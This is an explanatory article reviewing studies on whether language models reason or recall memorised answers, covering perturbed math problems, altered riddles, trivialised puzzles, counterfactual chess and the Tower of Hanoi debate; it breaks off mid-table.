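Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models Apple had tested, using an analysis that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change. The numbers in GSM-Symbolic were also larger than in the original problems, although the Apple team had concluded otherwise, and after adjusting for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant. When the models wrote Python programs and a computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer made a significant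 difference. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except reliance on patterns from training. So the Apple team was probably right about some small models and wrong to generalise to all of them. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results can't be extended to the strongest models.

Stronger evidence of fragility comes from problems with almost no arithmetic. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a template in which Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters one of the brothers has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is a sister too, and no number is above seven. GPT-4 tried each of four versions 60 times and was almost always right on one and almost always wrong on another. The models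 had no such trouble when asked how many girls there are in total, which is also *M* + 1, so the failures did not come from reading the problem or doing the addition. Reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on average, but their results still varied strongly between versions. The study covers one small family of puzzles, so it shows that this kind of failure exists but not how common it is.

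### An irrelevant remark

Adding a clause to a problem can reveal that a system relies on a rule that works only for one template, as the refund did in the shopping problem. In a problem from the Apple team's GSM-NoOp set, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted five and answered 185.

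When an irrelevant remark was added to each problem, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% on GSM-Symbolic to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop from GSM8K was significant for all 25 models. In a follow-up test, adding eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, to the prompt didn't help most of the models.

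But people usually mention things for a reason, so a model may take the remark that some kiwis are small as a hint not to count them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this explanation in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had never released its problem set, so Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant, such as the remark that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. With all the remarks included, the original drop reappeared. With only those 117, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is within noise.

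This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop, but it isn't conclusive. A score of 95% on 117 problems has a standard error of 2 points, so a real loss of a few points could go unnoticed. The language model used as the judge may also have kept remarks that language models can easily ignore. It would be better for people to choose the remarks before they are shown to any model. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every error. In one of Apple's problems, the prices given are current, and the remark is that they were 10% lower last year. The question was what the customer should pay now, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

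Irrelevant remarks still cause errors on harder material. *Wrong and More Confident* (July 2026) added such remarks to problems from a graduate economics exam without changing the correct answers. Accuracy fell by about 12 points, with or without a reasoning mode, and the models rated the altered problems as no harder than the originals. Here too, it would help to know whether human experts consider the remarks irrelevant.

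### Competition mathematics

School arithmetic no longer separates the best models, so researchers now make variants of harder tests. Test questions still leak into training data, at least for small models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined four small open models in October and found strong signs that all four had seen parts of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems. A minimal change to the wording of GSM8K made the signs of memorisation disappear.

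In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) changed the constants in problems from two American school competitions, the AMC and the AIME. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||*x*| − 1| + ||*y*| − 1| ≤ 1, which is 8. If every 1 is replaced with *a*, the area is 8*a*². When *a* = 3, the area is 72, so a model that repeats a memorized 8 will be wrong.

The reported drops average 47.9% of the original score on the 2023 AMC, but most of this comes from the scoring rule, which gives a model credit only if it solves every version of a problem, up to five. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each version would solve all five only 59% of the time. Light-R1-7B-DS, a small reasoning model, fell from 78.6% to 54.9% under this rule but averaged 75.8% over all versions. The strict score is a useful measure of reliability, but it isn't comparable with a score from one version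 per problem. Even under the strict rule, the much stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell only from 100% to 96.4%.

The Putnam, a competition for university students, is much harder. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, made five variants of each of 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 and tested 18 models. Four variants only rename the variables, for example with unrelated nouns, misleading terms or strings of random letters. The fifth changes the setting and the answer, but the same plan of proof still works. Renaming the variables lowered the models' scores only a little. Changing the setting lowered them more, and the drop was also large for the strongest models.

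This is the best evidence here that strong models still have trouble applying a method in a new setting, but the changed problems may simply be harder. One original problem asks for the best shape of a buoy made of two cones, and the ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. The variant has one cone and takes the same steps, but finding the ratio requires solving a cubic equation. The results are more reassuring when only the wording changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) made 13 kinds of textual change to AIME problems, and Hao and colleagues report that the leading models largely withstood them.

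*MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes, after which the original method still works, from hard changes, after which a shortcut for the original problem fails. A model that does worse after a hard change may be reusing the old shortcut, or the new problem may be harder. The wrong answers can help show which, especially if the tester designs the variant so that a remembered solution leads to one particular mistake.

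## Riddles without the trick, and familiar games with changed positions or rules

How can a cowboy arrive in town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday? The traditional answer is that Friday is his horse's name. If the cowboy leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. Someone who still answers that Friday is the horse has probably recalled the old riddle without thinking about the new one.

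Changing the numbers in a school problem can make it harder, but moving the cowboy's departure to Monday makes the riddle easier, so added difficulty can't explain a lower score on the changed riddle. Many language models still often answer as if there were a trick. The few results for models that reason before answering are better, but mixed.

### Thirty riddles and their altered twins

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would work. They gave the 30 original and 30 altered riddles to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit.

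The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. The scoring was fairly lenient, since Fascendini and colleagues also accepted unexpected answers that made sense. For example, one riddle was about a cowboy who arrived on Sunday and left on Monday, and the answer that he rode a horse called Sunday could still get credit.

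The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Riddles recalled | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The "recalled" column comes from a memorisation check. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of a real riddle, asked it to continue word for word, and counted how often the continuation nearly matched the original. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them. This proves little by itself, since a stronger model may be better at both.

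Across individual riddles, an increase of one standard deviation in how well a model recalled a riddle raised its odds of solving that riddle by 43% and lowered its odds of solving the altered twin by 24%. If recall were only a sign of general ability, better recall should have gone with better results on both.

A model that has memorized a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got 86% of the altered ones right, more than people did. The two models probably differ more in detecting when a memorized answer no longer fits than in what they have memorized.

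One could object that "How is this possible?" suggests there is something odd to explain, just as the remark about small kiwis suggests they shouldn't count. If nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, it is sensible to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that a model that guesses this way is still relying on the problem's appearance rather than its content. People mostly answered the same wording literally, so it excuses the models' mistakes less than the kiwi remark did.

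But the people had the advantage of not knowing the original riddles. They solved only half of the originals, and the researchers left out the few answers from people who already knew the riddle. So the altered riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might bring up the horse too, but this experiment didn't measure how often that happens.

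Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models used extended reasoning (reasoning text written before the answer), which is the study's main limitation. They turned it off for Qwen3.5 because its answers took too long, and ran the other models on default settings. The models wrote only a one-sentence explanation, so they had little opportunity to catch their own mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with extended reasoning turned on.

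### Famous puzzles made trivial

The closest evidence on reasoning models comes from *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Malek, Ge and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with as few edits as possible.

One of the puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour, and they can't. Divided by 3, the three numbers leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two of the numbers by 1 and raises the other by 2, which shifts all three remainders by the same amount, so the remainders always stay different. But if all the chameleons had one colour, the other two numbers would both be 0 and have the same remainder.

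Malek and colleagues changed 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings the whole island is maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes without mentioning this pairing. It went through the argument about remainders, found that they no longer rule out a single colour, and concluded that a single colour must be possible, which doesn't follow. Even a right answer on an altered puzzle can therefore come from a recalled method.

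Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. To find out how much of this was due to memory, Malek and colleagues retold 64 of the trivial puzzles with a different story. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. If a model can solve the trivial puzzle about fans but not the one about chameleons, its trouble comes from the wording of the famous puzzle and not from the logic. The results for five of the nine models in this comparison were:

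| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

With only 64 puzzles, each score has a standard error of about 5 or 6 points, so for most individual models, the difference between the last two columns could be due to chance. But all nine models did better with the new story. On the trivial versions, o3 did no worse than on the famous ones.

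The retold puzzles let us estimate how often a model gets a trivial puzzle wrong by repeating the old solution. Suppose this happens on a fraction *r* of the trivial puzzles, and the model solves the others at the same rate *q* as the retold ones. Its score on the trivial puzzles is then (1 − *r*)*q*, so *r* is 1 − (trivial score / retold score). This gives 37% for GPT-4o (1 − 33/52), 15% for o1 and 6% for o3. Human readers checked the solutions to all 97 trivial puzzles and found that GPT-4o had given a wrong answer by repeating the original solution almost exactly in 32% of them, and o1 in 23%. The two methods agree roughly, about as well as can be expected with so few puzzles.

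Even when the story was new, o1 solved only 59% of puzzles that were meant to be obvious, so memory does not explain all of its mistakes. Either some of these puzzles are less obvious than their writers thought, or the model also makes mistakes unrelated to famous puzzles.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL* and tested eleven models on both sets. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants. Prompting them to reason in a structured way raised their scores on the variants, but they still did better on the originals.

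### New riddles and missing clues

A *xiehouyu* is a two-part Chinese saying, and people often say only the first part. "Confucius moves house" suggests "nothing but books", because Confucius was a scholar. The word for books, *shū*, sounds like the word for losing, so the saying describes someone who keeps losing. Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, took 900 sayings from a dictionary and had linguistics students write new ones, keeping 243. The new sayings all depend on words that sound alike, and Hu and colleagues compared them with little-known dictionary sayings of the same type. For each saying, a model had to choose the right meaning from four options.

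Memory can't mislead a model about a new saying, because there is no old answer to repeat. It just doesn't help. A lower score on the new sayings could therefore mean that they are harder, so Hu and colleagues also tested more than 100 native speakers. People did almost equally well on both kinds:

| | Rare existing sayings | New sayings | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 68.6% | 2.9 |
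| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 64.9% | 30.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 95.5% | 81.8% | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 67.8% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | 83.9% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% | −0.2 |

The six leading Chinese models had an average gap of 23.6 points, compared with 5.1 for six American ones. Hu and colleagues think the Chinese developers probably trained on much more Chinese text, which would include rare sayings.

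The gap only measures how much a model's score on existing sayings exaggerates its skill with new ones. A large gap doesn't mean that a model reasons badly. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet solved about the same share of the new sayings, and Doubao solved more than either. The score on new sayings is a better measure of skill with unfamiliar sayings, and Gemini beat the native speakers on it by 24 points. Memory may have raised even this score, since most of the new sayings reuse a pair of similar-sounding words from an old one.

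Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, made puzzles impossible to solve by removing examples the solver needs. In a typical puzzle from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, the solver works out the words and grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences, then translates more sentences. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains the word *hoti*, meaning "is", and two of the questions require that word. When that example is removed, a model that relies on the examples should decline to answer those questions, but one that remembers the puzzle or knows some Pali can still get them right.

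Majmudar and Filatova made two versions of each of 53 puzzles, removing a random example from one and the example that seemed most important from the other. They told three models to write "N/A" if they lacked the information to answer. GPT-5.4 never declined a puzzle because of a deletion, Gemini 3 Flash did so twice, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 21 times out of 106. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original.

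That looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove recall. The scores cover all the questions in a puzzle, and a deletion usually leaves most of them intact. A solver can also sometimes reconstruct a missing word from parts of other words. Majmudar and Filatova reasonably leave the cause open. Their clearest finding is that the models rarely flag missing information.

### Arithmetic in base 9 and chess with swapped pieces

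*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, popularized the method of changing the rules of a familiar task, using it to test GPT-4 and other models of the time. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 35 + 48 is 84 in base 9, because 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over. A model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic answers 83. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start.

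The models usually did better than chance under the new rules, so they were not just repeating memorized answers, but they did clearly worse than under the normal rules. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the change, for instance by asking which number comes after 18 in base 9 (20). Models often passed these checks and still did badly on the task itself.

A test that switches to base 9 compares only two conditions, so it can't show whether performance declines gradually as a task becomes less familiar or collapses as soon as the usual rules change. Chess positions allow a finer comparison because they range from ones that occur in thousands of recorded games to ones that have almost certainly never occurred.

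### Chess positions sorted by familiarity

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the normal rules and varied the position. They couldn't see what the models had been trained on, so they used a public database of strong players' games as a substitute. They prepared 500 positions of each of three kinds:

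- Familiar positions come from openings and occur in at least 1,000 games in the database.
- Intermediate positions arise after ten random legal moves by each side and don't occur in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move. These are the percentages of illegal moves:

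| Model and reasoning setting | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

(The GPT figures are for moves written as a starting square and a target square, and the others are for standard chess notation. Pleiss and colleagues found the same pattern for the GPT models in both.)

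GPT-5 with minimal reasoning still made legal moves in 79% of the intermediate positions, so it had learned something more general than a list of positions. But what it had learned worked less well in positions that looked less like a real game. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence of this, because a knight moves the same way in every position.

However, the unfamiliar positions are also harder because they involve check far more often. With the pieces on random squares, the player to move is in check in 54% of unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of familiar ones. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, which makes most other moves illegal. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in unfamiliar positions occurred in check. In positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in intermediate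 positions to 51.7% in unfamiliar ones, a much smaller increase than across all positions.

Claude's 72% rate of illegal moves is also inflated by a limit on answer length. Pleiss and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of a word). Claude used them up in 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions, after starting to reason in writing although the prompt had told it to give only the move and a short justification. Without those answers, the rate was 54.3%.

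GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it used reasoning. With moderate reasoning, it made none in familiar or intermediate positions. In unfamiliar positions, it made illegal moves in 21.9% of those with check but only 0.9% of those without. So most of the remaining illegal moves came from a failure to deal with check, not a general inability to apply the rules to strange positions.

Pleiss and colleagues also used a chess engine to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times as large in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times as large with moderate reasoning. They take this increase as a sign that written reasoning mainly amplifies what the model has memorised. But a small denominator makes a ratio large, and GPT-5 with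 moderate reasoning lost only about 12 hundredths of a pawn per move in familiar positions. Reasoning reduced the average loss by about 550 hundredths of a pawn in unfamiliar positions and by only about 40 in familiar ones. These numbers fit the opposite conclusion at least as well, that reasoning helps most in positions where the model can rely least on memory.

### When people do worse too

People also find unfamiliar versions harder. Most adults would add slowly in base 9 and make some mistakes. Strong chess players rely on recognising familiar groups of pieces, so they would probably choose weaker moves if the pieces stood on random squares. Even for Leela Chess Zero, an engine that taught itself without studying human games, the average loss ranged from 4 to 54 hundredths of a pawn across the three kinds of position. So if a model does worse on an unfamiliar version, this alone doesn't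 show that it had been retrieving answers.

Pleiss and colleagues accept this for the quality of moves but not for their legality. They argue that a strange position should slow down someone who knows the rules, but not make them break the rules more often. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which novices and experts had to detect a double check. Both groups made errors less than 1% of the time, even when letters replaced the usual chess symbols. But that task was much simpler than finding a move, and Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the random positions. A fair test would also have to give people the position as a line of text, without a board, and many people would probably then make illegal moves too.

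Interpreting a drop requires a control, such as the drop for people or the model's score on the same problem with a new story. DeepSeek's gap of 30.9 points on the Chinese sayings is hard to attribute to difficulty because the gap for people is 2.9 points. Without a control, a drop of 5 points could come from either cause.

Where scores drop and what the wrong answers are also help show whether the task has become harder or the model is retrieving answers. If the task has become harder, scores should fall as it takes more steps, whether or not the original is famous, and the wrong answers should vary. If the model is retrieving answers, it should do worst on variants of the puzzles it has memorized best, even when those variants are very easy, and its wrong answers should mostly fit the original puzzle. The results on altered riddles fit retrieval well. The chess results are mixed. The models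 did worse in less familiar positions even when there was no check, but much of the drop came from positions that were also harder.

Checking whether extra reasoning helps doesn't distinguish the two causes well, because extra reasoning gives a model time both to carry out a long calculation and to notice that a remembered answer doesn't fit. Repeating the riddle test with extended reasoning on, and including people who already know the originals, would be more useful. If those people also kept bringing up the horse, the models' mistake would look much more like an ordinary human one.

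## The Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles made longer step by step

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of four puzzles that a tester can lengthen without changing the rules. Reasoning models solved the short versions, but beyond a certain length their accuracy fell to zero. A model that knows the right method but makes occasional mistakes would show much the same drop, so the result does not prove that the models do not really reason, though some readers thought it did. Later experiments suggest that such mistakes explain a large part of the drop on the Tower of Hanoi, the best-known of the four puzzles.

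### Four puzzles of adjustable length

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues chose puzzles because they distrusted mathematics benchmarks. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 AIME, while human contestants did better, so the 2024 problems may have leaked into the training data. With a puzzle, testers can choose the size and check every move with a simulator.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
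|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* discs to another peg | 2^*n* − 1 moves | 8 or 9 discs (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one free space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks | roughly proportional to *n* | by 30 blocks |

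The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc can move only when all the others are on the spare peg, so the player moves the other *n* − 1 discs there, moves the largest disc, and then moves the *n* − 1 discs back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* discs, then *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so the sequence runs 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, which is 2^*n* − 1. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

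No single move is hard to choose. In the shortest solution, every other move shifts the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disc where it is.

### The collapse

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to write out every move without running a program. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

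On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models and wrote much less. On medium-length puzzles, the reasoning models pulled ahead. On the longest, both kinds scored zero.

The reasoning text grew longer as the puzzles grew, but oddly, it became shorter again near the point of collapse, although the models were far below their length limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues also checked the candidate solutions in Claude's reasoning text. In easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. It found the right solution late in harder puzzles and did not find it at all in the hardest.

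In another experiment, the researchers put a method for solving the puzzle into the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take much less work than finding one. It made almost no difference, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. It then completes *L* moves without a mistake with probability *p*^*L*. For the Tower of Hanoi this gives:

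| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. Squaring a number close to 1 changes it little at first, but repeated squaring soon makes it drop quickly. If a model gets each move right 99.99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 90% with ten discs to 66% with twelve, 19% with fourteen and 4% with fifteen. On a graph of success against number of discs, the model seems to suddenly stop understanding the puzzle, even though its reliability per move has not changed.

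Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles of adjustable difficulty and also found sharp drops, often of more than 50%. They argue that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. But they also give the formula *p*^(2^*n* − 1) for the chance of getting every move right with *n* disks, where *p* is the chance of getting a single move right, and they note that it leads to a sharp collapse. An abrupt drop on the Tower of Hanoi therefore doesn't show which kind of model produced it.

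Apple's figures for DeepSeek-R1 fit the formula reasonably well. The model succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight discs, which corresponds to 99.3% reliability per move. At that rate it should succeed about 3% of the time with nine discs, and would have slightly less than an even chance of failing all of 25 attempts. Apple reports a collapse at nine discs. The formula fits short puzzles less well, since the same rate predicts only 81% success with five discs, where Claude was nearly perfect. Reliability per move probably falls somewhat as the puzzle gets longer.

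The Apple team tried to rule out an explanation of this sort by setting R1's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each word is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word. R1's accuracy still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine. Random word choice was therefore not the main cause, but the most probable word can also be wrong, and one wrong word in the 255 moves that eight discs require is enough to make the solution fail. There is also only one standard puzzle with eight discs, so repeated attempts at temperature zero should be nearly identical. Accuracy then has to jump from about 100% to about 0% at some number of discs.

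### What would point to a missing algorithm

If errors occur at a constant rate, the first one should come after about the same number of moves regardless of the number of discs. The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test of this because the shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle with ten. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve discs but got past move 100 with ten. They take this as a sign that the model applies its strategy inconsistently.

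Individual runs can't establish that. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time makes its first mistake within 50 moves in 39% of runs and gets past move 100 without one in 37%. If, over many runs, the first error came clearly earlier on average with twelve discs, that would be evidence against a constant rate.

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the Apple study had exposed an "inference horizon", a limit to how far a model's training lets it follow steps, and that models probably do not learn the algorithm most of the time. If he is right, a model's reliability should drop once a solution is longer than those it trained on. A tester could also start the model at a correct position halfway through and ask for one move. Mistakes that vary from run to run would suggest slips, while the same mistake at the same position in every run would suggest that part of the method is missing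 or wrong.

The experiment that supplied the method is evidence against the explanation that the models lacked an algorithm, at least for the Tower of Hanoi. Instructions should have helped if the models didn't know what to do, but not much if they knew the method and made mistakes in carrying it out. The experiment is harder to interpret for Checker Jumping, because the supplied method was a general search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. Carrying out this search by hand can take far more work than making the 24 moves of the solution.

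### Objections and replies

One early objection was that the models had reached their token limit. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that the model Claude Opus largely wrote, estimates ten tokens per move. At that rate, twelve discs take about 41,000 tokens, which is within Apple's limit of 64,000, and thirteen take about 82,000. But the collapse came at eight or nine discs, where the list of moves takes only 2,550 or 5,110 tokens. Lawsen had first calculated a much lower ceiling by assuming that models rewrite the whole list at every step, and later corrected this.

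Lawsen's revised argument is that the models stopped early even though they could have continued. In one replication, a model's list ended with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early may explain some failures and perhaps the shrinking reasoning text. However, a shortened list should be correct up to where it stops. In the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple team replied that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. They also removed all puzzles with more than twelve discs.

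Two other experiments support Apple on this point. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, and none of their answers hit the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in a series of short requests, each continuing from the last position. It still failed consistently with about eight discs or more. They conclude that the model's thinking is part of the difficulty, but their test only rules out a shortage of space. One wrong move in any request still ruins the whole solution, so a small chance of error on each move still adds up.

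Lawsen's objection to the river-crossing puzzle was more damaging. Apple had included puzzles with a three-person boat and more than five pairs, which have no solution, and gave the models zero for failing to solve them. The revised paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The team indirectly conceded the error by explaining that the puzzle's dynamics change at six pairs, where a boat for four works best. They also pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which does have a solution.

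When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds because the solution repeats the same two steps for 197 crossings: two pairs cross together, then one pair brings the boat back. No pair separates, so no one breaks the rule about agents. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a shorter puzzle with very few ways to solve it. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when comparing different puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the growth of the solution as one of three properties that limit how well a model can learn a puzzle, along with the number of available moves and how local their effects are.

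Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. Apple replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who uses software to solve an integral hasn't shown that they understand integration. This is fair, since the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example and a model could recall it. But in that case the model has the algorithm in some form, so lacking it can't be why the model failed to list 255 moves. Together, the two results suggest that the models could state the method but not carry it out reliably.

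Bubeck raised the most sweeping objection, the training quirk in older models. He told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have this problem. He did not explain the quirk, but training that favoured short answers, for instance, could account for the shrinking reasoning text. He gave no new results, but agreed that it would be interesting to revisit the old ones. Giving a newer model the same puzzles, again without tools, would be an easy way to check his claim.

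### One move at a time

If small errors cause the collapse, correcting them should prevent it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system asks a model for one move at a time and shows it only what it needs for that move. It repeats the question until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, and it discards badly formatted answers because they are more likely to be wrong. Small non-reasoning models were good enough for this system.

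If a model is right with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, voting until one move leads by *k* votes selects the correct move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). For a model that is right 99% of the time on each move, the chance of solving the 20-disc puzzle perfectly is practically zero without voting, about 34% with a required lead of three votes, and about 99% with a lead of four. A model that scores near zero on Apple's curve can therefore still get almost every individual move right. However, people had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the experiment tested how well the system carried out a plan rather than whether it could make one.

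Voting helps only if the right move is also the most common answer. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping and measured errors at each step. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step with up to twelve discs. On Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors. But on a few "hard steps", o4-mini was wrong more than half the time with twelve or more checkers of each colour, as was GPT-5.2 with fifteen. Taking more votes on those steps makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

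A constant error rate can't explain this pattern. The models were given the strategy and still misapplied it in particular positions. But the hard steps differed from model to model, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of these steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead and combining overlapping predictions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs.

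### Newer models and longer steps

Models newer than GPT-5.5 can still collapse on long tasks. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models reconstruct a hidden logical formula term by term. At each step, the model receives all the terms found so far and 32 new examples. It has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example, remove that contribution, and use what is left to pick the next term from 220 possibilities. The formulas are random, so the model can't have memorised them.

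| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, running code |
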